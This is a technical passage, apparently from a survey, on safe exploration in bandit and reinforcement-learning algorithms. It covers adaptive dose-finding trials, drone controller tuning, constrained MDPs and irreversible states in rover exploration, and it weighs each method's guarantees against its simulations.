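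They prove no comparable bound for their more practical versions, which assume a toxicity curve with two unknown parameters. One version, TS_A, never skips an untested dose and excludes any dose with more than an 80% probability of being more toxic than the right one. They simulated 2,000 trials of 36 patients for each of nine sets of toxicities. The table shows the results for the six doses used above.

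| Method | Trials that recommend the right dose | Patients on doses above the target |
|---|---|---|
| Continual reassessment | 53.9% | 28.6% |
| Thompson sampling, toxicity curve | 47.2% | 33.2% |
| TS_A | 44.3% | 15.7% |
| Thompson sampling, unrelated doses | 20.2% | 29.2% |

TS_A nearly halves the share of patients on doses that are too toxic, but it finds the right dose less often. Across all nine problems, it found the right dose more often than continual reassessment in five, though by only 0.1 percentage points in two of those. It gave fewer patients a dose that was too toxic in every problem that had such doses. The results with unrelated doses show how much a trial of this size depends on the assumed curve.

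Aziz and colleagues also simulated the 3+3 rule, but their results don't match their description of it. When the lowest dose has a toxicity of 0.30, the rule should reject every dose in 51% of trials, but they report 30%.

Aziz and colleagues also considered methods for best-arm identification, such as Sequential Halving, which tests all the remaining doses equally and then drops the worse half. With 36 patients and six doses, it would begin by giving two people the highest dose, which they call highly unethical. Its theorem guarantees a 95% probability of finding the right dose in the example only if the trial has about 17,000 patients.

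### SEEDA

Newer cancer drugs often block a specific molecule in the tumour. Once the drug has blocked nearly all of it, a higher dose adds toxicity but little benefit. The best dose is then the lowest one that gives the greatest efficacy within the toxicity limit, so the trial has to measure both efficacy and toxicity.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, propose an algorithm for this called SEEDA. It uses a toxicity curve with one unknown power a, as in the continual reassessment method, and assumes nothing about how efficacy changes with the dose. It first tries every dose once, including the highest. For each later patient, it does the following:

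1. It estimates a from the results so far.
2. It adds a margin to a and keeps every dose whose toxicity would then be within the limit.
3. It gives the remaining dose with the highest upper confidence bound on efficacy.

The test in step 2 is optimistic because it adds the margin to a, and a higher a means lower toxicity. A dose therefore stays available until the data show that it is unsafe, as in Chen and colleagues' doubly optimistic rule. Shen and colleagues instead describe the doses that pass as safe with high confidence. The theorems are consistent with the optimistic reading, since safe doses stay available with high probability from the start, while unsafe ones are reliably excluded only after enough patients.

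SEEDA therefore enforces the toxicity limit softly. Its theorems bound the expected number of patients on unsafe doses by a constant that doesn't depend on the trial's size. This constant can exceed the number of patients in a real trial. With six doses, δ = 0.05, both of the algorithm's tuning constants set to 1 and a gap of 0.5 between a and the nearest value that puts a dose at the limit, its main term is about 395 patients. With suitable settings, regret in efficacy grows as log n.

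The safety constraint applies to the average toxicity over the whole trial. In the main simulation, the limit was 0.35 and the six doses had toxicities of 0.01, 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60. Efficacy rose from 0.1 to 0.6 at dose 3 and then stayed flat. SEEDA kept average toxicity at about 0.20, but it gave 17% of patients (about 155 of 900) one of the two unsafe doses. The average stayed under the limit because the other patients received doses with low toxicity, as can happen under a total budget.

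SEEDA, which cannot tell doses 3 and 4 apart, recommended dose 3 in 47.2% of trials. A version that assumes a plateau in efficacy recommended it in 86.6%. The continual reassessment method gave 63% of patients an unsafe dose, largely because it aims for the dose with toxicity closest to 0.35, even if that dose is over the limit. In this problem, that dose has a toxicity of 0.45.

Aziz and colleagues ran TS_A on the same problem with only 60 patients. It recommended dose 3 in 59.4% of trials and gave an unsafe dose to 8.2% of patients, or about five per trial.

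### Late side effects and irregular responses

A bandit learner usually sees the result of one choice before it makes the next, but side effects can take weeks to appear. *Sitravatinib in combination with nivolumab plus ipilimumab* (2025) describes a trial of three cancer drugs given together, which followed each patient for nine weeks and planned to enroll about 27. Treating patients three at a time and waiting for each group's results would have taken at least 81 weeks. The design instead let new patients start while others were still under observation, and predicted the missing outcomes from the follow-up time remaining. Those predictions add uncertainty that the bandit theorems above do not cover.

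Observed toxicity and benefit also don't always rise steadily with dose. *Stochastically Constrained Best Arm Identification with Thompson Sampling* (2025) reports that in the rheumatoid arthritis trial mentioned earlier, the infection rate was 25.9% at 25 mg, 18.4% at 75 mg and 29.3% at 300 mg. The drug helped almost the same share of patients at 75 mg and 150 mg. The high infection rate at the lowest dose may be due to chance, but if it is real, a model that assumes toxicity rises steadily with dose would be wrong about which doses are safe.

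Counting only severe toxicity can also miss much of the harm. In a 2026 breast cancer trial, *Dalpiciclib plus chidamide in HR+/HER2− advanced breast cancer*, one of the four patients on the highest dose combination had severe toxicity. That rate of 25% was just below the 26% at which the design would have stopped raising the dose, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6% to 81%. All four patients had to interrupt treatment within the first two cycles because of side effects.

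### What regulators recommend and what trials use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) no longer considers the maximum tolerated dose a good default for most modern cancer drugs. The FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) explains that lower doses may work about as well with fewer side effects. Patients may also take these drugs for months or years, so even mild side effects can make them stop treatment. The guidance recommends comparing several doses, preferably with patients assigned at random, and setting rules in advance for stopping if toxicity is too high. It is not binding, but the agency can put a trial on hold if the dose is not adequately justified.

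This advice only partly fits bandit designs. A bandit algorithm concentrates patients on the dose that looks best, which leaves less data for comparing it with other doses. But the FDA allows trials to stop enrolling patients at a dose after an interim check of safety or efficacy. In November 2026 it published draft advice on first trials in people with solid tumours, *Early-Phase IND Protocol Recommendations for Solid Tumors*.

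*Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model-Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* (October 2025) says the 3+3 rule is still the mainstream method because it is simple, but gives no count of trials. The sitravatinib and dalpiciclib trials both used a newer method, the Bayesian optimal interval design. This design compares the share of patients with severe toxicity at the current dose with limits fixed in advance, then raises, keeps or lowers the dose. Doctors can read each decision from a table, as with the 3+3 rule, but the design uses all the results at the current dose. A version from August 2026, *BE-BOIN*, also treats extra patients at lower doses that already look safe and active, which provides some of the comparative data the FDA wants.

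The evidence for bandit designs comes mainly from simulations and existing trial data. For example, *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (2025) uses one Thompson sampler for efficacy and another for safety, and accounts for each patient's characteristics. Its results agreed with those of a recent mid-stage trial, but the algorithm did not choose the doses in that trial.

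## When can a many-step task be treated as a single bandit choice?

A dose-finding trial involves one choice per patient, whereas a flying robot adjusts its motors many times a second, and each adjustment changes the position and speed from which it makes the next. The standard model for tasks like the robot's is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state s and the learner takes an action a. The learner then receives a reward and perhaps a cost, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Many tasks are divided into episodes of a fixed number of steps H, after which the system returns to its starting conditions.

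### A whole policy as one arm

Bandit guarantees apply directly to a many-step task if every episode starts afresh and the learner follows one policy throughout each episode. The expected total reward of an episode then depends only on the policy. We can treat each policy as an arm, each episode as a round, and the episode's total reward and cost as the arm's reward and cost. The proofs only need rescaling, because the total reward over H steps lies between 0 and H when each step's reward is between 0 and 1.

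Treating a many-step task as a single bandit choice requires very little knowledge of the system. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* explains that the learner doesn't even need to know the control law, as long as it can set some of the law's parameters and measure what happens.

The cost can also be a worst case over the run instead of a total. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using the smallest distance to an obstacle during a run as a safety score. A limit on that score covers every moment of the run, but the guarantee concerns the expected score, so it holds only on average over runs.

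Episodes can start afresh without starting from the same position. If the starting position varies at random in the same way each time, the variation is just noise. But episodes don't start afresh if a battery drains from one flight to the next, because one episode then affects another.

### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this approach on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. They used SafeOpt-MC, the version of SafeOpt with separate safety constraints, and counted each flight as one trial.

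In the first test, the algorithm tuned two numbers in a simple controller, which set how strongly it corrects errors in position and how strongly it damps speed. In each trial the drone had to move one metre, and the algorithm reduced five seconds of flight, or 350 measurements, to a single score. The safety rule was that no setting should perform significantly worse than the starting one. In 30 flights the algorithm tried no unsafe setting, although the search range included some that would certainly have caused a crash. Plots of the flight paths show that the drone responded poorly at first and quickly and smoothly by the end, but the paper gives no percentage for the improvement.

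The second test used a more sophisticated controller, also with two parameters, and scored only how closely the drone followed its target. When the only safety rule was a minimum score, the algorithm moved toward very aggressive settings, which amplified sensor noise, and the researchers stopped after a serious crash. They then limited the drone's rotation to 0.5 radians per second, and the algorithm stopped expanding its search before it reached unsafe settings. The crash shows that a guarantee covers only what the user has chosen to measure. In this case the score measured average tracking, which can be good even when the drone is close to losing control.

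In a third test the drone flew in a circle at 1 metre per second, with limits on both tracking error and rotation. Berkenkamp and colleagues then treated speed as a context, a condition set before each flight and held constant during it. Results at one speed helped certify settings for slightly higher speeds. The drone safely reached 1.8 metres per second, beyond which its tracking error would have exceeded the limit. The best settings at that speed were less aggressive than those at 1 metre per second.

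These flights are good evidence that the approach can work on a real machine with two parameters to tune. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because the multiplier in the confidence bounds was the rule-of-thumb value of 2. There were also too few flights to rule out a risk of a few percent per flight, though the paper gives the number only for the first test.

### What this view leaves out

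Treating each policy as one arm makes the number of arms enormous. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic policies. If the policy may also change from step to step, a five-step episode has 3⁵⁰ policies, or about 7 × 10²³.

A learner that treats the 59,049 policies as unrelated needs at least that many episodes to try each one once. If totals are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the default has αμ₀ = 0.05, Conservative UCB's safety term KL/(αμ₀) rises from 80L with four alternatives to about 1.2 million L with this many policies. Under a hard limit on each episode's cost, the learner could not try any new policy, because unrelated policies give no information about each other's safety.

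Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid this by assuming that similar parameters produce similar flights. But the search space grows exponentially with the number of parameters. In the first test, each of the two parameters ranged over 14 length scales, so the space contained about 200 patches one length scale wide. Four such parameters would give about 38,000 patches, and six would give about 7.5 million. Long episodes can also make the assumption less plausible. If a small difference between two policies' behaviour grows by 10% at every step, it is 117 times as large after 50 steps.

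The learner also discards what happens within each episode. Two policies that agree in nine states out of ten may produce nearly the same episodes, but a learner that records only totals cannot use one policy's results to predict the other's. And a limit on an episode's total cost still allows a severe cost at a single step.

### Optimism and pessimism within an episode

A learner that records every step can do much better. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are only 30 state-action pairs. Each pair has one reward, one cost and ten transition probabilities, so 360 numbers determine every policy's expected total reward and cost. If these numbers can differ at each of five steps, there are 1,800.

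Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use this structure to limit each episode's expected total cost to τ. A constrained MDP is a Markov decision process with such a limit. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a known safe policy whose expected cost c₀ is below τ. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It estimates all the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from past episodes.
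2. It raises each cost estimate by 1 + HS times a confidence radius, where S is the number of states. The 1 allows for error in the cost itself. The HS allows for error in the transitions, since each of S probabilities may be wrong and the remaining steps may cost up to H.
3. If the safe policy's estimated cost is still at or above the midpoint between c₀ and τ, it plays that policy again to collect more data.
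4. Otherwise it considers every policy whose raised cost estimate is at most τ, and plays the one with the highest optimistic reward.

The learner can solve step 4 as a linear program whose size is proportional to the number of states, actions and steps, so it doesn't need to check every policy.

The proof adapts the argument behind LC-LUCB. The best policy may not be certified yet, so the algorithm needs a larger reward bonus to keep its estimates optimistic. The LC-LUCB proof uses an action partway between the known safe action and the best one. The proof here instead uses a mixture of policies, in which a weighted coin flip before the episode decides whether the learner follows the best policy or the safe one throughout. Some ordinary randomised policy visits each state-action pair as often on average as this mixture does, so it has the same expected reward and cost. The algorithm's search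 therefore includes a policy equivalent to the mixture.

For example, suppose a five-step task has a cost limit of 2. The safe policy costs 1, and the best policy costs 2 and earns 4. The learner overestimates the best policy's cost as 2.5, and the safe policy's estimate has fallen to 1.4, below the midpoint of 1.5. A half-and-half mixture then has an estimated cost of 1.95, so it passes the test, but it might earn only half of the best policy's 4. OptPess-LP multiplies the ordinary reward bonus by

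1 + 4H/(τ−c₀)

which is 21 here. If the cost estimate is too high by 0.5, the ordinary bonus for the best policy is at least 0.25, and the extra 20 times that amount adds at least 5. The best policy's estimated reward is therefore at least 9, and the mixture's is at least 4.5, more than the 4 that the best policy actually earns. Whatever policy the learner chooses scores at least as high.

With probability at least 1−δ, no episode's expected cost exceeds the limit, and regret over K episodes is of order

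H³·√(S³AK)/(τ−c₀)

where A is the number of actions. This leaves out logarithms and a term that hardly grows with K. Pacchiano and colleagues call the result a direct extension of their bandit work.

Going from 10 states to 20 raises the number of deterministic policies from 59,049 to about 3.5 billion but multiplies this bound by only 2.8. The bound is still loose. With 10 states, 3 actions, five steps and a gap of 1, it exceeds the total reward available for about the first 1.9 million episodes, even if we ignore constants and logarithms.

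Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm for a learner that knows the cost of some safe policy but not the policy itself. It uses the shrinking margins of the earlier bandit algorithm for running totals. Its total violation stays below a constant that doesn't depend on K. However, cautious episodes can offset violations in other episodes, so the guarantee is weaker than a limit on each episode.

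### How caution can spoil optimism

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) places the limit on every step instead of every episode. It assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in d known features of the state and action. The learner can then use the confidence ellipsoid from linear bandits to find a certified set of actions in each state. Besides what LC-LUCB needs, the learner must know a safe action for every state it might enter.

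Before each episode, the algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, works backward from the last step. It estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state, with a bonus for uncertainty. During the episode, it takes the certified action with the highest estimate.

In this setting, caution in one state can distort the learner's choices in earlier ones. Suppose the first step leads either to state X, where the best reward is 0.6, or to state Y, where it is 1. At Y, the learner can't yet certify the best action as safe, only one that earns 0.5, halfway between the best action and a safe action that earns nothing. With an ordinary exploration bonus of 0.05, the learner values Y at 0.55, so it always goes to X. Unless data from elsewhere help, it never learns enough about Y to certify a better action there, and it earns 0.4 less than it could in every episode.

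A cautious action now can also make good later states harder to reach. Because the transition probabilities are linear too, an action halfway between the safe one and the best one leads to the best action's next states only half the time. If those states yield a further reward of 4 and the safe action's next states yield none, the halfway action loses 2 in expected reward compared with the best action. In a bandit problem with rewards between 0 and 1, a halfway action could lose at most 0.5.

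Amani and colleagues therefore use a bonus factor that grows with the length of the episode. If the safe action in the current state costs c₀, the factor is

1 + 2H/(τ−c₀)

For a five-step task with a limit of 0.5 and a safe action that costs 0.2, this is about 34, compared with 5 for LC-LUCB in the earlier example with the same costs.

The proof then works backward. After the last step no reward remains, so the estimated and true values are both zero. If the learner does not underestimate the best safe value of any state at step h+1, the same holds at step h. This is because some action on the line from the safe action to the best one is certified, and the larger bonus makes up for all the reward lost by stopping short of the best action, including future reward. In the example, the learner would estimate Y's value to be at least 1 and would go there.

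In 20 simulated runs of 10,000 episodes with three steps each, SLUCB-QVI never broke the limit, while an ordinary algorithm that subtracted a multiple of the cost from the reward did. Amani and colleagues tuned the width of the confidence bounds, so the simulations do not directly test the proven bounds.

### An error in the proof and its repair

Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found a mistake in the regret proof in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*. The learner estimates the value of one step from its own estimates for the next, and both depend on the same data. The usual way to handle this dependence is to prove a confidence bound that holds for every value function the learner might produce. This works if each of those functions is close to one of a limited number of representative functions. The number of representatives required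 is called the covering number.

Without a safety constraint, a small change in the estimated value of each action causes only a small change in the value of the state, because the learner always chooses from the same actions. Amani and colleagues relied on this argument. But the set of actions certified as safe changes with the data, and a small change can remove the best action. Suppose the reward equals the action, and the actions run from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1. If the upper limit on certified actions falls from 0.67 to 0.66, the best available reward drops from 0.67 to about 0.33.

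LC-LUCB's assumption of star-convexity, which Amani and colleagues also make, prevents such jumps. If the learner can choose any point on the line between the safe action and the best one, tightening the limit slightly shortens the action slightly. Roknilamouki and colleagues use this to bound the covering number. When the safe action has zero cost, their corrected regret bound is of order

(1 + 1/τ)·√(log(1/τ)·d³H⁴K)

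ignoring other logarithms. The new factor is √log(1/τ), which is only about 2.1 even when τ is 0.01. The error did not affect the safety guarantee, because the learner observes costs directly and does not need value estimates to certify an action.

Some tasks have gaps between their safe options. A merging car may be able to wait or to accelerate hard, while anything in between would cause a collision. For such cases, Roknilamouki and colleagues add a first phase in which the learner tries small random variations on the safe action. This phase makes the certified set stable enough for the regret proof to work, whereas Safe-LUCB explores first to certify the best action. The method still needs a small region of available actions around the safe one, and short unbroken lines of actions near the limit.

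In a simulated merging task, the learner had to stay in its lane while a separate module prevented collisions. It never left its lane, and after a first phase of 2,000 episodes, its regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes. The theorem can require far more cautious episodes, about 8 million with five features and values of 0.1 for the two distances in the assumption, even without noise.

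### The default's budget over episodes

The conservative constraint transfers most directly. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, the default is an existing policy π_b, and the version for episodes requires

V(π_1) + … + V(π_k) ≥ (1−α)·k·V(π_b) for every k

where V is a policy's expected total reward in one episode. This is Wu and colleagues' constraint with policies in place of arms. Every default episode adds αV(π_b) to the budget, because it begins from the same starting state however badly the previous episode went.

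The learner tests each optimistic policy against the budget as Conservative UCB tests a new arm. It calculates the lower bounds from a model of the individual steps, so it doesn't have to try each policy separately. The proof again counts how often the learner can fail the test. Assuming that every mean reward is at least some r_b above zero, the number of default episodes is at most of order

H⁵S²A·log(T/δ)/(αr_b(αr_b + Δ_b))

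where T is the total number of steps and Δ_b is the smallest difference, over all states, between the best policy's value and the default's. The denominator has the same form as in the bandit bounds, and the number still grows only logarithmically with T. The other factors are large, however. With 10 states, 3 actions, five steps, αr_b = 0.05 and Δ_b = 0.1, the expression is about 125 million before constants and the logarithm.

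*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) examines whether a learner can meet the same constraint without modelling the transitions.

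## What must be added when actions change the state and may be irreversible?

Methods that learn over episodes rely on the system returning to its starting conditions after each episode. A rover on Mars can't be reset this way. It has to drive to every place it examines, and one wrong move may leave it permanently stuck.

### A safe state can still be a trap

Suppose the rover's world has only four states. Each state has a safety score, which must be at least zero.

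| State | Safety score | Possible moves | Safe path there? | Safe path back to base? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6 | Stay, or drop into the pit | – | – |
| Pit | 0.4 | Climb onto the slope | Yes | No |
| Slope | −0.3 | Go to the base or the plateau | – | – |
| Plateau | 0.5 | Go down to the base | No | Yes |

The pit meets the safety threshold, so a learner that checked only the score could go there. But the pit's only exit is the slope, so the rover would have to stay in the pit forever or make an unsafe move. The plateau is also safe, and the rover could get home from it, but can reach it only over the slope. The rover therefore has to stay at the base, even though three of the four states are safe.

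The learner therefore also needs a safe path to a new state and a safe path back to the states already known to be safe. Kim and colleagues call these conditions reachability and returnability. Both hold automatically in a bandit problem, because every arm is available in every round.

### SafeMDP

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, add these conditions to SafeOpt. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the learner knows exactly where each action leads, with no randomness, but not which states are safe. It starts from a seed set of safe states, and the learner must be able to travel between any two of them without leaving the set. A single safe state where the learner can stay is enough. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

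1. It certifies states near those in the previous safe set, using SafeOpt's confidence intervals and Lipschitz rule.
2. It removes any certified state that is more than one move from the previous safe set, or from which no path through certified states leads back to that set.
3. It picks the remaining potential expander with the widest interval, sends the learner there by the shortest safe path and takes a measurement.

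In the four-state example, suppose the Lipschitz constant is 2 and the base's score is at least 0.5. If the pit and the plateau are each 0.2 from the base, step 1 certifies both, because their scores must be at least 0.1. It does not certify the slope, which is 0.5 away. Step 2 then removes the pit because it has no certified exit. It also removes the plateau because the rover cannot reach it in one move. If step 1 had also certified the slope, the pit would have stayed, because the path back is allowed to go through states the rover has not yet visited.

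The theorem states that, with probability at least 1−δ, every state along the learner's route meets the threshold. After a finite number of measurements, the safe set also contains every state that the learner could safely reach and leave if it knew the scores to within ε. The bound on this number has the same form as SafeOpt's and is just as loose. It also does not count the steps between measurements, although the learner may have to cross the whole safe area to get from one to the next.

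### The Mars terrain test

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover, using height data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the safety limit at 25. Because the rover can go down some slopes that it cannot climb, they applied the limit to moves instead of places. The area had a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe move.

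| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Safely explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach |
| No preference for expanders | Safe, but explored only a small part of that area |
| No return condition | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety threshold | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

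The comparison shows why the learner needs both the threshold and the return condition. It is weaker evidence of how often SafeMDP fails, because it covers one area and the researchers had to tune the model's settings to get safe and useful exploration. They also replaced the multiplier from the proof with a fixed one, which is √2 by their formula. This puts the lower bound about 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, and a single normally distributed value falls below such a bound about 8% of the time.

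### Exploring only where the task requires it

SafeMDP maps everything it can safely reach, which wastes measurements if the rover only needs to get to one place. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces an add-on called GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration). Another algorithm, which need not consider safety, proposes targets, and GoOSE determines whether the learner can safely visit them.

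GoOSE keeps a pessimistic set of states that it has certified as safe, reachable and returnable, and an optimistic set of states that might still qualify. The other algorithm proposes a target from the optimistic set, and GoOSE then does the following:

1. If the target is in the pessimistic set, the learner goes there.
2. If not, GoOSE ranks the uncertain states by their usefulness for reaching the target, for example by the length of the route through them. It then measures a certified state that could help certify the highest-ranked ones.
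3. It updates both sets and repeats the process until it certifies the target or rules it out. If it rules the target out, the other algorithm proposes a new one.

GoOSE also certifies chains of states faster. If the data on each of ten states in a row are enough to certify the next, SafeMDP needs nine rounds to certify the whole row, while GoOSE needs one. GoOSE's safety guarantee is like SafeMDP's, and in the worst case it still has to explore everything.

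In tests on 64 routes across Mars terrain, GoOSE needed 30.0% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path, and its exploration cost was 12.7% of SafeMDP's. In 800 artificial worlds, it needed 2.5 times fewer measurements. Part of this advantage comes from the choice of task, because SafeMDP cannot take a destination into account. A third method, SEO, had 0.7% of SafeMDP's exploration cost on the Mars routes, but it needed about five times as much computation per round as SafeMDP and is not guaranteed to find a path when one exists.

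Like earlier work, *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) requires a safe way into and out of each new state, but it aims to use less computation.

### When the learner doesn't know where actions lead

Checking that the learner can return is harder if it does not know the results of its actions. If those results are deterministic, a smoothness assumption can help. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues) uses a Lipschitz assumption to guarantee with certainty that the learner never visits an unsafe state.

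*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) allows transitions to be both random and unknown. The learner starts with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible set of transition rules. Suppose the learner is a robot that someone may recall at a random time, for example because it is running out of fuel. A policy is safe at level 0.9 if some return policy would then bring the robot home with probability at least 0.9, averaged over the belief.

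This definition applies to policies because a list of safe states and actions is not enough. If a move has a 1% chance of breaking the robot, the robot has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 such moves. The return policy must also work when the robot does not know which transition rules are true. Suppose a cave has two exits, one leading home and the other over a cliff, and the robot cannot tell which is which. A way home certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

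Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets a given safety level is NP-hard in general. No known algorithm can therefore do it in polynomial time for every problem. They instead use a stricter condition that is easier to check. It replaces the unknown transition probabilities P with their averages p, then adds a correction for each action a in state s:

σ(s, a) = the sum over next states s′ of E[min(0, P(s′) − p(s′))]

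Without this correction, the averages can be misleading. Suppose a rover is in a pit, and its wheels either always grip the walls or never do, with equal probability. Its true chance of getting out is 50%. Under the average model, each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, so the chance of escaping within ten attempts is 99.9%. The correction subtracts 0.5 per attempt, which reduces the calculated chance of escape to zero. The stricter condition errs on the side of safety, but it may reject policies that are safe enough.

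The learner first finds the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that meets the stricter condition, and repeats both calculations after every step. Moldovan and Abbeel applied this method to grids of up to 50 by 100 squares. It doesn't guarantee that the learner explores everything it safely could. Turchetta and colleagues note that its safety level applies to each step separately, not to the whole run.

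### Random moves with known probabilities

GoOSE assumes that a move always has the same result, but a rover may skid on sand. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to moves with random results. The learner knows the probabilities of these results but, as in GoOSE, does not know the safety scores.

With a finite number of states, the learner may move only if every state where it could land is certified and has a safe way back. The way back must stay within the certified states and have some chance of reaching the earlier safe set. A random slip may delay the return, but if the certificates are correct, the learner eventually returns with probability 1.

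Shinde and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that moved to the intended square with probability 0.35 and otherwise slipped to one of two squares beside it. Their method reached the goal without a violation in all 80 runs. A version of GoOSE that could check its next intended state and replan broke the safety limit in 65% of runs. This is strong evidence for planning for random moves, but 80 safe runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3.7%.

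For continuous states, the method assumes normally distributed movement errors and checks only whether the likely landing area is safe. It no longer guarantees a way back, so the robot may get stuck. In 425 runs, it broke the limit 6.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the version of GoOSE. Shinde and colleagues mainly blame poor settings of the Gaussian process. Letting the robot become less cautious whenever it ran out of targets raised its success rate from 70% to 88%, but also raised violations to 9.9%.

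### Learning random dynamics from repeated runs

In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) do not assume that the learner knows the probabilities. Their learner chooses a control and uses it for a whole run. A control is a rule with a few adjustable numbers, such as a rule for steering a drone in gusty wind. The runs start from the same conditions, as they do when each policy is an arm, but the learner must also find out which controls make a reset possible.

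The learner runs each chosen control many times. From the results, it estimates where the system is likely to be at each moment, the probability that the system is in the safe region, and the probability that it ends where a reset is possible. Smoothness assumptions let the learner extend these estimates to similar controls. Among the controls whose lower confidence bounds on both probabilities are high enough, it next tries the one with the most uncertain predictions.

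The learner must know at least one control that is safe and allows a reset, as well as upper bounds on the RKHS norms of the safety and reset functions. The theorem then guarantees, with high probability, that under every chosen control the system is in the safe region with probability at least 1−ε at each moment of a run, and can be reset at the end with probability at least 1−ξ.

The first condition is weaker than staying safe throughout a run. With ε = 0.1, a drone could spend a randomly timed tenth of every flight in the unsafe region. The second condition leaves a risk that accumulates over runs. With ξ = 0.1, the chance that 20 independent flights all end where a reset is possible could be as low as 12%. If a failed reset means losing the drone, ξ has to be very small.

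The proof can also require many runs per control. This number grows faster than the number of controls tested, though only slightly faster if the system is very smooth. For a system with four state variables whose probability densities have about seven well-behaved derivatives, 100 controls would need on the order of 4,000 runs each, ignoring constants and logarithms. In simulations with ε and ξ both set to 0.1, the mean squared error of the safety predictions across the whole range of controls was 0.70, compared with 0.002 without safety limits. The limits kept the learner from testing much of that range.

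### Abstaining when losses have no limit

A learner can also handle irreversible actions by asking someone who knows what is safe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) let the learner consult a mentor and apply the answers to similar states. The learner's regret and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so it asks for help less often over time.

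Liaw and Plaut study a learner without a mentor. They use a bandit model, so actions do not affect later rounds. In each round, the learner sees an input x of n numbers and either abstains, which earns zero and gives no information, or commits, which means following an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount in a single round.

The expected reward from committing is positive at the origin, which represents the most familiar input, and has a Lipschitz constant L. So the possible loss grows with an input's distance from the origin.

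An optimistic learner commits on an unfamiliar input because the reward might be 1. If rewards were bounded, it could make up for a bad result later, but if L is 1 and the input is 1,000 units from the origin, committing could lose 999. Liaw and Plaut prove that if the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite, then for some reward function, any algorithm that always commits in round one has infinite expected regret. This rules out standard methods that start by trying every arm, such as UCB.

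Caution does not always keep regret low. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, L is 1 and every input is 1,000 units away. Committing once could lose 999, while always abstaining could forgo a total reward of 1,000, and the learner can't find out which is true without committing. In problems like this, where the distance grows with the number of rounds T, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

Their algorithm therefore explores only within a trusted region, which extends about ln T from the origin. It divides this region into small cubes and does the following in each round:

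1. If the input is outside the trusted region, it abstains.
2. If the input is inside, it computes an upper confidence bound on the reward in that cube, with an allowance for differences within the cube. It abstains if the result is negative.
3. Otherwise, it commits and uses the reward to update its estimate for the cube.

Inside the trusted region, the algorithm is still optimistic, but the region's size limits how much it can lose at once. With 10,000 rounds, L = 1 and a single input number, the radius is about 9.2, so the expected loss from any one commitment is at most about 9.3.

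If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, expected regret is of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

for fixed L and noise. The first term covers learning inside the trusted region, and the second covers rewards that the learner forgoes by abstaining outside it. Regret is sublinear because the trusted region eventually includes almost all inputs.

The bound is useful only for very long runs. With a one-dimensional input and a million rounds, the first term is about 1.9 million before constants, while always abstaining would lose at most one million. The first term falls below the number of rounds only after about 24 million rounds, and the bound gets worse with more input dimensions. The algorithm must also be given the noise scale, the number of rounds and L.

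The guarantee limits expected total loss but does not rule out harm, since the learner may have to lose several times in a bad cube before it starts abstaining there. The trusted region also grows with the length of the run, so the algorithm accepts larger single losses in longer runs. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any given loss stops being catastrophic if the run is long enough. They suggest trap states as an alternative model of irreparable harm, because a learner that cannot leave a bad state keeps losing reward until the run ends.
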